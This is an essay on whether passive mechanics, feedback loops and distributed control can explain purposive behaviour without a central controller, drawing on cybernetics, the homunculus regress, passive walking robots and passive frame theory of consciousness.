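# Can passive mechanisms explain purposive behaviour without a central controller?

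## What the question asks

Purposive behaviour is behaviour that reaches the same end from different starting points and by different means, and that corrects itself when something disturbs it. People and animals show it all the time. For example, someone comes home to a dark room and feels along the wall for the light switch. The hand bumps over a picture frame, drifts too low, comes back up, meets the edge of the switch plate and stops. The person wanted the light throughout, and may have been talking to somebody else while the hand searched. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about what produces such behaviour.

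What guided that person's hand toward the switch? The wall helped. Lee and McShea (2020) use the same example in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, and on McShea's theory the shape of the wall is part of what directs the hand. The joints and muscles of the arm, signals from the fingertips and a desire for light also contributed, and a memory of where switches usually are put the hand at roughly the right height. Perhaps processes like these can add up to the pursuit of a goal without any of them commanding the rest, or perhaps something has to be in charge of them. If nothing is in charge, it is unclear whether we can still say that the person meant to turn on the light.

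### The marks of purposive behaviour

Philosophers of biology usually look for two signs that a thing is pursuing a goal. One is persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and the other is plasticity, the tendency to find a course to the goal from different starting places. A homing torpedo shows both. The noise of passing whales may draw it off course, but it turns back towards the ship once they have gone, and it finds the ship whether it started from the south or the west. Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more likely a thing is to move towards the goal than it would be by chance. They measure plasticity by comparing the length of the thing's path with a straight line from the same starting distance. The closer the two lengths are, the more plastic the behaviour. They tried these measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person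 following a heat gradient, and concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

A marble in a bowl shows why these signs are too weak. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, and it rolls back if pushed. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble passes both tests, though nobody thinks it has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding a condition about independent variables, and Bedau considers the ways of reading it. Requiring the system to depend on at least two independent variables excludes the marble but not a pendulum on a rubber band, because the band's length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum but not a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it. Bedau attributes all these failures to the attempt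 to define goals without mentioning value. One could instead accept the marble as goal-directed, but then nearly every physical process that settles down would also count, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

An older test works better for the marble. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings with Romeo. A magnet draws the filings, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Air bubbles that rise into an upturned jar of water stay at the top, whereas a frog swims back down, finds the rim and gets out. James called the difference "the fixed end, the varying means". The frog's detour matters because the animal has to move away from the air to reach it. A crooked path alone is weak evidence of purpose, since a stream will flow round a boulder, but no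 stream runs back uphill to look for a way past a dam. The marble fails this test too, because a ridge across the side of the bowl would hold it for good.

James went further and took the pursuit of ends by a choice of means as the sign of a mind. The examples don't support going that far, and he knew of experiments in which headless frogs switched to another means when the usual one failed.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, explained correction after disturbance mechanically, in terms of negative feedback. Signals from the goal show how far off the machine or animal is at each moment, and that error drives the next movement to reduce it. They compared a machine whose corrections overshoot with a patient who has a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When the patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand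 swings more and more widely until the water spills. Feedback need not continue throughout an action, though. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for visual signals to alter the strike, so it has to aim beforehand.

### Three senses of "passive"

It is useful to call a process mechanically passive only when it runs on physical forces alone, with no sensing and no command. A rolling marble qualifies, and so does the swing of a relaxed arm when the shoulder moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues instead called behaviour passive when its energy comes from outside the thing that behaves. Their definition is less useful here because it groups a thrown stone with a soaring bird, which rides on the energy of the air but watches where it is going and adjusts its wings.

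Other processes are reactive, meaning they act only when a stimulus triggers them. An automatic door opens only when it senses a visitor, but it is not mechanically passive because it uses its own power to open. The standard biological example is the reflex, a response that a stimulus triggers through a fixed pathway, although physiologists have disputed how fixed the pathway must be.

Passive consciousness is the view that conscious experience makes information available to the systems that produce action but does not itself decide what to do. Passive frame theory, from psychology, is one version. The view places no limit on how sensitive or inventive those systems can be, so a person can accept it and still deny that behaviour is reactive, or that the mechanics of the body explain much of it. Evidence that a leg swings freely in walking has no bearing on what consciousness does.

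### Three senses of "central controller"

In its weakest sense, a "central controller" is a selector, a single place through which competing actions must pass and where one of them wins. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) describes how this could work in someone choosing between a carrot and some crisps. Once the person has noticed the food, evidence for each possible action builds up, with some noise, in its own counter. The first counter to reach its threshold determines the response, such as eating the carrot. The race by itself selects an action, but no part of it represents what a carrot is or a goal such as eating well. The usual candidate for a selector in the brain is the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei near its centre. The *Basal ganglia* chapter of the textbook Computational Cognitive Neuroscience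 describes them as the bridge between the neocortex and the motor networks of the brainstem, a position that suits a selector.

A goal-holder represents the current goal and biases the other components towards it. A thermostat's temperature setting is a goal-holder, but a thermostat that runs a single heater has no selector, because no actions compete. People seem to need something more flexible. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler argued against the feedback account by pointing out that people search for the Holy Grail, which sends back no signals because it does not exist. If the Grail cannot guide the search, something in the searcher has to represent it.

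Neuroscientists tend to look for that something in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In *Goal-direction and top-down control*, Buschman and Miller (2014) suggest that two systems work together. One, centred on the basal ganglia, quickly learns simple, fixed goal-directed behaviours. The other, centred on the prefrontal cortex, gradually learns abstract or long-term ones. Both systems learn to pursue goals, so they don't quite match the division between selector and goal-holder. Still, the proposal gives a reason to doubt that control must be a single job done in one place.

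An inner agent, or homunculus (Latin for "little man"), is a part that understands the situation and decides for the whole, as a captain does for a ship. A ship on autopilot has no inner agent on board, but it still has a goal-holder, the set heading.

Some systems have none of these and still keep to a goal. Bedau's example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends directly on the concentration in the blood. Neither organ directs the other, and no central controller directs them both. This is distributed control, which results from interactions among many parts, none of which directs the others. It plainly works for blood, but it is much harder to say whether it could work for a person who changes plans halfway through the day.

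### The homunculus regress

A theory of purposive behaviour can't rely on a controller whose own purposes are left unexplained. A captain can explain a ship's course because someone asking about the ship isn't asking how captains come to have purposes, but the theory has to explain exactly that. Suppose a person's hand found the light switch because some part of the brain wanted light, knew about switches and sent the hand to find one. The theory would still have to explain how that part has a purpose and pursues it intelligently. Adding another agent inside that part would repeat the problem without end, and if the part's purposes have some other explanation, that explanation might have worked for the whole person from the start.

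In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami applies the regress to perception, arguing that a homunculus that reads the brain's signals would need its own brain, with another homunculus in it. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* (2025) uses the same regress to argue against the theory that the nervous system predicts the sensory results of its own movements. It argues that something must interpret the prediction, and then something else must interpret that interpretation.

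The regress starts only if the part has the ability being explained, and a selector does not need that ability. The race between carrot and crisps is decided when one quantity reaches a threshold before the other, which could also happen with two buckets filling under two taps. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), a paper on free will in biological and artificial systems, summarises the reply as "a gate is a comparison, not a judgement". A goal-holder need not understand its goal either. A thermostat's setting acts on the heater through a circuit, without anyone inside to read the dial. The same reply greatly weakens the complaint about predictions, since a circuit can subtract a predicted signal from an incoming one without interpreting either.

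A component with a modest name can still be an unexplained controller. Verbruggen and colleagues argue that psychologists replaced the single executive in the head with many smaller ones, such as "response inhibition" and "updating", and never explained how these work. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the "planners" and "controllers" in theories of movement. The criticism is valid where nobody has specified how the planner works. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Banishing the Homunculus*, accept that accounts of the prefrontal cortex have often had this fault, and try to correct it by specifying the neural and computational mechanisms behind working memory, the short-term store that keeps a goal or rule active.

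A less familiar objection does apply to selectors. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (2024) describes a controller that picks one of two subordinate parts to act, without involving either of them in the choice. To choose well, it needs some indication of which part will do better. This can come only from a built-in bias or from learning from the results of finished actions, because only the final outcome shows whether a choice was correct. Any controller separate from what it controls faces this difficulty. A race between candidate actions mostly avoids it, since the evidence for each action determines which one wins. Unlike the regress, the difficulty is a lack of information, and solving it does not require another mind.

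Philosophers have a general method for explaining intelligence without an inner agent, or homunculus. Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and William Lycan all proposed explaining an intelligent ability by a team of parts, each simpler and stupider than the whole, then explaining those parts by stupider ones still, until the parts at the bottom need no intelligence. Nizami doubts that Dennett's version gets rid of the homunculus. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, worries instead that the method is too strict. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, which is no problem for physicists because they have equations for rotation. She argues that mathematical models of decision-making are starting to do the same for mental capacities, so a part may share a capacity with the whole and still help to explain it. If she is right, the problem with an inner agent is that it leaves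 deciding unexplained, not that a part of the brain decides.

### Intention and its two appearances

A person feeling her way along a wall can be an agent without having an inner agent that directs her. *Conscious Control over Action* (2015) argues that an agent who exercises control is in charge of her behaviour, but that it is too strong to identify her with the conscious states that contribute to it.

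Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what raising your arm involves beyond the arm going up. The most widely accepted answer is the causal theory of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry credits the theory's modern form to Donald Davidson. According to the theory, a movement is an action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. For example, a person wants light and believes that pressing a switch will bring it. The desire and belief together cause an intention to press the switch, and the intention causes the movement.

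Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and he goes to a barber who sells both. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry may have gone only for the haircut. Davidson held that the difference between the two desires can then only be that the desire for a haircut caused him to go.

The words "in the right way" are needed because a belief and a desire can cause the movement they favour without making it intentional. Davidson himself imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man on the end of his rope and knows that he could simply let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he does not let go intentionally. Some philosophers reply that the mental states must also guide the movement while it happens and adjust it to circumstances, which the climber's panic does not do. That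 reply brings the theory close to the marks of purposive behaviour, with the intention as the goal-holder. The theory does not require an inner agent, since the causes are states and events within the person. Some critics object that a chain of such events leaves the agent out.

An intention is a state of being set on doing something. It guides the action, and the agent can usually put it into words. The appearance of intention is different and comes in two forms. From outside, it is an observer's impression that a thing is acting on purpose, which people form very easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry cites 1944 work by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel on the tendency to explain even the movements of animated shapes by desires, beliefs and intentions. Dennett thinks it appropriate to attribute such states wherever doing so helps predict behaviour.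 Most causal theorists also require that the thing really has the right states inside it.

To the actor, intention appears as a feeling of meaning to act. James observed that people button their clothes and play the piano while thinking about something else, so an onlooker may see purpose where the actor feels no decision. An actor can also feel a clear intention that an onlooker doesn't see, as when a parent lies still to avoid waking a child. Neither the actor's feeling nor the onlooker's impression proves that an intention caused the behaviour.

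Theorists hold five positions on this question, some of which are compatible. Some think that body mechanics and feedback are enough. Others think that consciousness supplies information while unconscious systems select the action, or that control is spread across many parts. Still others think that behaviour needs a controller, or that intentional action needs an agent. Three disputed points test these positions: where reflex ends, whether behaviour changes when the value of its outcome changes, and whether the feeling of intending to act accurately indicates a cause of the action.

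## The case that body mechanics and feedback are enough

When someone walks across a room, their legs swing forward, their feet land in suitable places and they usually recover from small stumbles. Some engineers, biologists and psychologists think the brain does much less than work out where every joint should go. They think the body's structure, the forces around it and a few simple loops from sensor to muscle produce most of the behaviour that people attribute to a controller. The strongest version of this view is that purposive behaviour needs nothing else.

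### Walking without a controller

The clearest support comes from machines that have no controller. McGeer (1990) described a two-legged machine with no motor that, once started down a shallow slope, settles into a steady gait much like human walking. The standing leg works as an upside-down pendulum, with the hip travelling in an arc over the foot. The other leg hangs from the hip and swings forward under its own weight, and when it lands the legs change roles. The machine gains energy as it descends and loses some at each footfall.

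Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a more lifelike version with knees, arms, soft heels and specially curved feet. It weighs 4.8 kilograms and walks at about half a metre per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees, using 1.3 watts. Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance travelled. This machine's cost of transport is about 0.054, which matches the sine of 3.1 degrees because its only source of energy is its own descent.

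A machine like this can't walk on level ground. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) presented three robots that can, because small motors replace gravity as the power source. The one from Cornell University had a cost of transport of about 0.2, roughly the same as a person's. The paper estimates 3.2 for Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, sixteen times as much. Machine Design's *They walk like men* attributes the difference to Asimo's control of every joint angle at all times, which requires very precise actuators. The comparison slightly favours the Cornell robot, since Asimo could also turn and climb stairs.

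The powered robots are reactive rather than mechanically passive. In the Cornell machine and its counterpart from Delft, sensors detected the foot touching the ground, and the motors received a simple on or off signal once per step. These robots show that walking needs very little control, not that it needs none. They also show that a designer can save effort by not keeping the robot stable at every instant. A robot that tracks a planned path with every joint is controlled to stay stable throughout each step, whereas these walkers fall during part of every step and are stable only over many steps.

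Animals' bodies help them in a similar way. Their legs swing like pendulums, with muscles and tendons acting as springs, and experiments on frogs whose spinal cord no longer connects to the brain suggest that limb stiffness can itself draw a leg towards a position. In *Passive propulsion in vortex wakes*, Beal, Hover and colleagues (2006) put a dead trout in flowing water behind a cylinder, which shed whirlpools from alternating sides. The whirlpools bent the limp body back and forth, and the bending produced enough thrust to overcome drag and move the fish upstream.

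An onlooker who knew nothing of the experiment would surely have said that the fish was swimming. Live trout use the same effect. When they swim behind a cylinder in fast-flowing water, their muscles show very little electrical activity, mostly towards the front of the body, which suggests that the head begins any small corrections. Those corrections matter because a dead trout cannot look for a good wake or return to one after drifting out. The surroundings can supply the movement and even the energy for it, but a live fish has to keep itself in a place where this happens.

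### A wheel without a rim

A walking machine with no sensors can recover from a stumble. The simplest model of such a passive walker is a wheel with spokes but no rim. It rolls down a slope by tipping from one spoke to the next, much as a walker vaults from leg to leg. Suppose all the mass is at the hub, each spoke has length l, and neighbouring spokes are an angle 2a apart.

In one step the hub travels 2l sin a along the slope, so it drops by 2l sin a sin(slope). The energy from this drop goes into speed. Setting the two equal shows that the squared angular speed rises by

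G = (4g/l) sin a sin(slope),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Then the next spoke hits the ground. Until that moment the hub was moving at right angles to the old spoke, and the impact removes whatever part of its motion points along the new one. A fraction cos 2a of the speed survives, so the squared speed shrinks by a factor of cos²(2a). If x is the squared speed just after one impact, then just after the next it is

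x′ = cos²(2a) · (x + G).

The wheel rolls steadily when x′ equals x, which happens at

x = G cos²(2a) / (1 − cos²(2a)).

With eight spokes, 2a is 45 degrees and cos²(2a) is one half. The steady value is then simply G, and any departure from it halves at each step. For example, with spokes a metre long on a 5-degree slope, G is about 1.31 radians squared per second squared. If a push raises x to 3.31, the following values are 2.31, 1.81 and 1.56. The wheel recovers only because a fast wheel loses more energy at each impact than a slow one, while both gain the same amount from the slope. But if something slows this wheel until x is below about 0.91, the hub can't get over the next spoke and the wheel rocks to a halt.

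The wheel is stable but not purposive, although it has some claim to a goal by the usual signs, persistence and plasticity. Purposive behaviour needs a goal that stays fixed when conditions change, whereas the wheel's steady speed depends on a balance between gain and loss that shifts with the slope. If the slope steepens to 10 degrees, the steady value of x rises to about 2.61, and the wheel then recovers to that value instead. Still, a body this stable leaves any controller with less to correct.

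### Holding an end fixed

Unlike the wheel, a car's cruise control can hold a nearly steady speed by changing the fuel supply. In Gary Cziko's example from *The Things We Do*, the driver reaches, say, 65 miles per hour and presses a button to set that speed. When the car climbs a hill, the system feeds the engine more fuel to maintain it.

The arithmetic of negative feedback can look just like the wheel's. Suppose an automatic helm checks a boat's heading every second and removes half of any error. A boat that starts 20 degrees off course will be 10 degrees off after one second, then 5, then 2.5. The helm differs from the wheel when conditions change. If a wind turns the boat by 3 degrees every second, the boat settles 6 degrees off course, where the helm removes as much error each second as the wind adds. A helm that removes 80 per cent of the error reduces this to 3.75 degrees. If the captain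 sets a new heading, the same mechanism takes the boat there. But the correction can be too strong. A helm that turned the boat by two and a half times the error would swing it from 20 degrees on one side to 30 on the other and then to 45 on the first, like the cerebellar patient's hand.

Such a loop can be very crude. Cziko's chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the example of a toilet tank. When the water falls after a flush, a float falls with it and opens a valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and closes the valve again. The distance between the float and the valve holds the tank's goal, because it sets the water level. The owner can change that level by adjusting the distance.

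Rosenblueth and colleagues built a general account of purpose on loops like these. It grew out of war work by two of them, Wiener and Bigelow, on an anti-aircraft device. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at a thing's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal organisation. They called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement has no final condition to reach.

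"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Scientists distrusted the word because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. In a feedback loop, the present error drives the correction, so nothing has to act backwards in time. The paper then ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggests that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. The ranking doesn't require a new kind of mechanism at any point between the amoeba and the person.

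### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 paper's definition admitted too much. The paper counts any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings as behaviour, so a perfectly static object "behaves" when the things around it move, as Taylor (1950) observed in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. The paper also leaves "correlation" undefined, and Taylor took it in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A runaway lawnmower that runs on its own fuel and ends up against a particular tree reaches a definite relation to the tree, but nobody thinks it was looking for it. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

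Taylor also objected that some goals don't exist. Nahas (2025), in a history of these debates in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts that Taylor's paper already made Scheffler's point about the Holy Grail. A goal may also be a state that nothing has reached yet, such as the adult form of a growing animal. Even a torpedo is better described as aiming at the destruction of a ship than at the ship, and while the torpedo is running there is no destruction yet to send signals back.

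Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They asked the reader to picture a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. They also widened their classification to allow purposeful behaviour in passive things, such as a compass needle.

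The concession about the compass weakened the case, because a needle that swings back to north is much like the marble in the bowl. The car is a better argument, because the man on the road has good reason to treat both cars alike, and a science of behaviour may too. But the example settles the matter only for someone who already agrees that purpose lies in behaviour, and Taylor did not. In a rejoinder he explained purpose by desire and belief, using both words loosely. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him "believed" that it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair.

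Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, points out that both sides accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. This is a problem because one could easily describe the rimless wheel as having negative feedback, since it loses more speed at each impact the faster it goes. Its equation has the same form as the helm's. To tell the two apart, one has to know whether anything fixes the end independently of the conditions, which a record of inputs and outputs can show only if somebody varies those conditions.

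### Controlling what is sensed

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, used such variation as his method. Powers (1978) complained that the arguments about inner purposes, including his own, had all been qualitative and had settled nothing. His central claim was that a natural control system is organised around its inputs, not its outputs. On this theory, an animal makes whatever movements keep what it senses close to a reference value.

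In a tracking task, a person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a target while the computer adds a hidden disturbance to the cursor's position. Suppose the hand always settles at 49 times the remaining error, in the direction that reduces it. A disturbance of 10 centimetres will then leave the cursor 0.2 centimetres off target, with the hand 9.8 centimetres to the other side. The hand's movements mirror a disturbance the person can't see, and the cursor hardly moves. Somebody who recorded only the hand would find large, apparently aimless movements and miss that they keep the cursor near the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues had come close to this idea when they wrote that in voluntary action we select "a specific purpose, not a specific movement".

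Powers drew a test from this: an observer disturbs something that the system might be controlling and sees whether the system cancels the effect. Tilting the slope changes the rimless wheel's speed and nothing opposes the change, so the wheel does not control its speed. The lawnmower misses the tree if someone moves it, whereas the torpedo turns when the ship changes course. The test largely answers the objection that the definition is too broad, and it lets an observer identify a goal without assuming one beforehand. But the goal identified this way may be narrower than the designer's. The torpedo controls the direction from which it picks up the ship's noise, and Taylor was right that nothing in it responds to whether the ship sinks.

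Feedback can also explain some behaviour directed at a state that never comes about. A thermostat set to 30 degrees in a draughty barn will run its heater all night, although the barn never reaches 30 degrees. The sensed temperature and the set point both exist, and the difference between them is enough to keep the heater on. Searching for the Holy Grail requires more, because the searcher also has to represent the Grail. Feedback can use that representation, but it does not explain how the searcher came to have it.

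Powers's theory therefore puts a goal, or reference, in every feedback loop. This weakens the case against a central controller less than it may seem to, because the reference can be as simple as the water-level setting in a toilet tank, and one loop's reference need not govern the others.

### Several loops in one body

A creature with a few such loops can look purposeful. Nahas describes a thought experiment from 1915 by the psychologist Edwin Holt. A swimming animal has an eyespot on one side, and light on it makes a fin on the opposite side flap. With only this reflex, the animal turns in circles. If it also has a matching eyespot and fin on the other sides, it turns towards whichever side gets more light and so swims to a lamp. A third reflex, triggered by heat, keeps it from burning itself. Holt held that behaviour directed at an object in the outside world appears only when reflexes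 combine.

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg took this much further in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, which imagines small carts with two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side, the cart turns towards a lamp and charges at it. If each speeds up the wheel on its own side, the cart veers away. If light slows the wheel on the same side, the cart turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it. Braitenberg gave these carts names such as fear, aggression and love, partly as a joke about how readily observers see purpose in moving shapes. He argued that building such a cart is much easier than working out its wiring from its behaviour, so observers tend to guess at something too complicated.

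Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built real robots on similar lines from the mid-1980s. He arranged their control in layers, with no central map or plan. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors on its own, but a higher layer could override signals in a lower one.

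One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach whenever its wheels stopped, and its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers. The hand received no signal that a can was coming. If a person put a can between the fingers, the hand gripped it and the arm drew back as usual. Each step changed the robot's situation in a way that set off the next. This is a strong case for the view, since fetching a can looks like a task that needs a plan. Its weakness is that the overrides act as a selector, and Brooks had decided in advance which layer should prevail.

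Later robots provide evidence both for and against the importance of passive mechanics. In 2025, Comoretto, Overvelde and colleagues at the Dutch research institute AMOLF described in *Science* a robot with soft tubes for legs. A constant flow of air makes the legs kink and spring back, and they fall into step through the body and the ground, without control signals. The robot changes its gait when it moves from land to water, and versions of it avoid obstacles and move towards light. Most humanoid robots of 2025 and 2026 take nearly the opposite approach. A trained neural network sends the joints new target angles many times a second, and a feedback loop at each joint moves it towards its target. These robots walk, run and recover from shoves, so passive mechanics cannot be necessary for good walking. The case that animals rely on passive mechanics therefore has to rest on its energy efficiency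 and on measurements of the animals themselves.

### Set points and choices

The humanoids also show that feedback and command can work together. A feedback loop needs a reference, and in those robots the neural network supplies it. Powers thought something similar happens in animals, where the output of one loop sets the reference for the loops below. When someone tries to stay in their lane in a crosswind, the car's position determines the steering angle they want, which in turn determines where they want their hands. This hierarchy explains where every reference comes from except those at the top.

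The philosopher Hans Jonas used this question to challenge the 1943 account. According to Nahas, Jonas imagined replacing a ship's pilot with a feedback mechanism. The mechanism can keep the ship on course, but staying on course was only a means to something the pilot wanted. If the pilot was following orders, the purpose was the commander's, and that still needs explaining. Jonas thought the explanation ends in the organism's need to keep itself alive. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, added that living things create new set points when their surroundings challenge them, which a thermostat does not do.

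Part of this is less mysterious than Jonas suggested. In a fever the body regulates itself to a higher temperature than usual, so a patient at 37 degrees may shiver. Signals from the immune system raise the set point, and natural selection can explain why they do, without any need for a commander. For references that an animal acquires during its life, Powers proposed that trial and error keeps altering the loops until basic bodily quantities return to their proper levels. Either explanation could be correct for hunger or body temperature, but neither fits someone who remembers on the way home that there is no milk and turns towards the shop. That set point appeared within a second or two, from a thought about tomorrow's breakfast, before any bodily quantity had gone wrong.

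Choosing between goals is even harder for this view to explain. Suppose a thirsty antelope sees a lion near a waterhole. One loop moves it towards the water and another moves it away from the lion, and both are working properly. If the two simply add together, the antelope will stop at the distance where they cancel and get thirstier, still within reach of the lion. To do better, it has to give up one goal for a while and pursue the other fully. Each loop registers only its own error, and neither error measures the value of a drink relative to the risk from the lion.

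## The case that consciousness supplies information and does not decide

The thirsty antelope needs some way for its thirst and its fear of the lion to act together on one set of legs. According to passive frame theory, consciousness makes this possible. Morsella, Godwin and colleagues (2016), in *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, argue that conscious experience presents an animal's surroundings and urges to the unconscious systems that move its muscles, and that those systems produce the action. A reply to critics, *Passive frame theory* (2016), calls consciousness "passive albeit essential", meaning that it chooses nothing but the animal could not behave sensibly without it.

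### The creature in the cave

To find the purpose of consciousness, Morsella and colleagues start with experiences such as a toothache, a smell or the urge to scratch an itch. Many other theorists start with its most sophisticated uses, such as language or understanding other people. Morsella and colleagues' main example is an imaginary mammal, roughly human but without language and unable to scare itself by imagining something frightening. It has been resting for hours in a warm cave and can see an opening, but has not tried to leave. When it smells smoke, it goes out through the opening, though hesitantly, because it still wants to stay where it is warm.

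They call each thing the creature experiences a conscious content, and everything it experiences at one moment the conscious field. Before the smoke, the field contains the warmth and the sight of the opening. The smell of smoke then enters the field and brings an urge to get away, while the urge to stay persists. The opening looks the same, but the creature now responds to it differently. The theory gets its name from the way the other contents of the field "frame" the response to any one of them.

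### Urges that compete for the same muscles

Much of what the brain does to guide behaviour never becomes conscious. People having epileptic seizures have sung, pedalled and jumped while apparently unaware of anything. The brain also combines a great deal of information unconsciously, so Morsella and colleagues find it too broad to say, as many theorists do, that consciousness is for bringing information together. In the McGurk effect, someone who watches a speaker mouth "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" hears "da", without sensing that the two signals disagreed. Reflexes, such as jerking a hand back from a hot pan, join a sensation to a movement without needing consciousness. The pupil responds to both light and emotion, and people don't feel the two influences being combined.

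People notice when they want to make two incompatible movements. A swimmer under water feels an urge to inhale and a determination not to. Someone carrying a dish that is too hot wants both to drop it and to get it to the table. Both conflicts involve skeletal muscles, which people can move at will, unlike the smooth muscle of the gut and the iris. The hands can't both hold the dish and drop it, so the two urges have to affect a single movement. Morsella and colleagues compare the muscles to one steering wheel with several drivers. They think that without consciousness only one driver could steer at a time, and the swimmer would inhale.

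Their first tenets therefore restrict consciousness to letting competing urges influence the skeletal muscles together. Digestion fits this fairly well. People are aware of chewing and of needing to empty the bladder, because these have to be coordinated with whatever else they are doing. They don't normally feel the gut pushing food along, because that never needs such coordination.

The theory can also explain why a wink feels different from a blink, even though both use skeletal muscle to close the eyelid. When a puff of air makes someone blink, a single route leads from the eye to the lid, and no other urge influences it. A guest who winks at a friend may also want to keep a straight face because the host is watching, and both urges affect the same eyelid. A blink can also involve conflict, as when someone feels the urge to shut an eye while trying to keep it open for eye drops.

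The claim that only skeletal muscle benefits from conscious experience is more doubtful. In a commentary published with the article, Andreas Keller points out that imagining a favourite dessert makes the mouth water, although skeletal muscle does not control the salivary glands. He also imagines a scavenger watching a predator eat. The sight of food increases the scavenger's flow of saliva and fear reduces it, so its glands are subject to much the same conflict as its legs. Keller accepts that an unconscious process might cause both the image of the dessert and the saliva. But such a process might also cause both a conscious urge and the movement that follows it, so this reply would undermine the theory's own examples. His objection counts against limiting the benefit to skeletal muscle, but it leaves open the broader claim that experience informs the systems that act and does not direct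 them.

### From an image to a movement

Conscious contents can influence the muscles only if they come in a form that the motor systems can use. Morsella and colleagues propose that all conscious contents, including urges, resemble perceptions. Someone reaching for a cup sees the hand move and feels it arrive, but does not experience the instructions to the separate muscle fibres. Speakers often find out their exact words only as they say them. On this view, an urge to move the arm left is like a faint perception of the arm moving left, which fits reports that stimulating perceptual areas of the brain can produce an urge to move.

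The theory takes its account of what happens next from ideomotor theory, a nineteenth-century idea that James popularised. As people move, they learn which movements have which effects. Ideomotor theorists think the connection then also works in reverse, so that the idea of an effect triggers the movement that usually produces it, with no need for a separate act of will.

One objection is that people often imagine doing things without doing them. James answered that a second, incompatible idea stops the first from producing movement. A person who pictures her finger bending will bend it unless she also pictures it staying still. The conflict arises in the motor systems and not in the conscious field, because she can experience both ideas at once and only the two movements exclude each other.

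Ideomotor theory suits purposive behaviour well because it separates the end from the means. A person who wants light has in mind the pressed switch or the lit room, and her motor systems can bring it about with a fingertip, or with an elbow if her hands are full. The idea of the effect represents the goal, but this does little to show that the idea has to be conscious, and many present-day ideomotor theorists take no position on whether it does. Experiments such as the Stroop task, in which a printed colour word interferes with naming the colour of its ink, show that perceiving something can activate a response nobody intended. They don't show that the conscious experience of the word, rather than the brain's processing of it, activates the response.

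### Contents that cannot change one another

Knowing that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length doesn't make them look the same. Someone running barefoot over hot sand to reach water can keep running but can't switch off the urge to lift her feet. Morsella and colleagues call contents like these encapsulated, meaning that other contents cannot alter them. They consider this an advantage because an animal that could wish away its pain would lose the protection that pain gives, and an animal that has eaten its fill still needs to be able to see food.

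Encapsulation also explains why the creature kept seeing the opening for hours when it had no use for it. The process that produced the sight had no information about whether the creature was about to need it. Two commentators, Dom Massaro and Bill Rowe, asked why the creature was conscious of anything before the conflict began. Morsella, Godwin and colleagues replied in *Passive frame theory* that the field operates continuously and is especially useful during a conflict.

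They take encapsulation much further than optical illusions require. In their view, no conscious content can directly change another or lead to the next. Suppose someone works out 17 times 6 in her head. She thinks "60", then "42", then "102", and it seems to her that the first two thoughts produced the third. On this theory, unconscious processes produced all three, and the conscious "60" did not help produce the "102". Conscious contents can still affect later ones indirectly, because they can prompt actions such as silent speech, and the words a person says silently become new contents. If repeating "sixty" under her breath helps her keep the number available, the conscious thought contributes to the sum, but only through a motor system.

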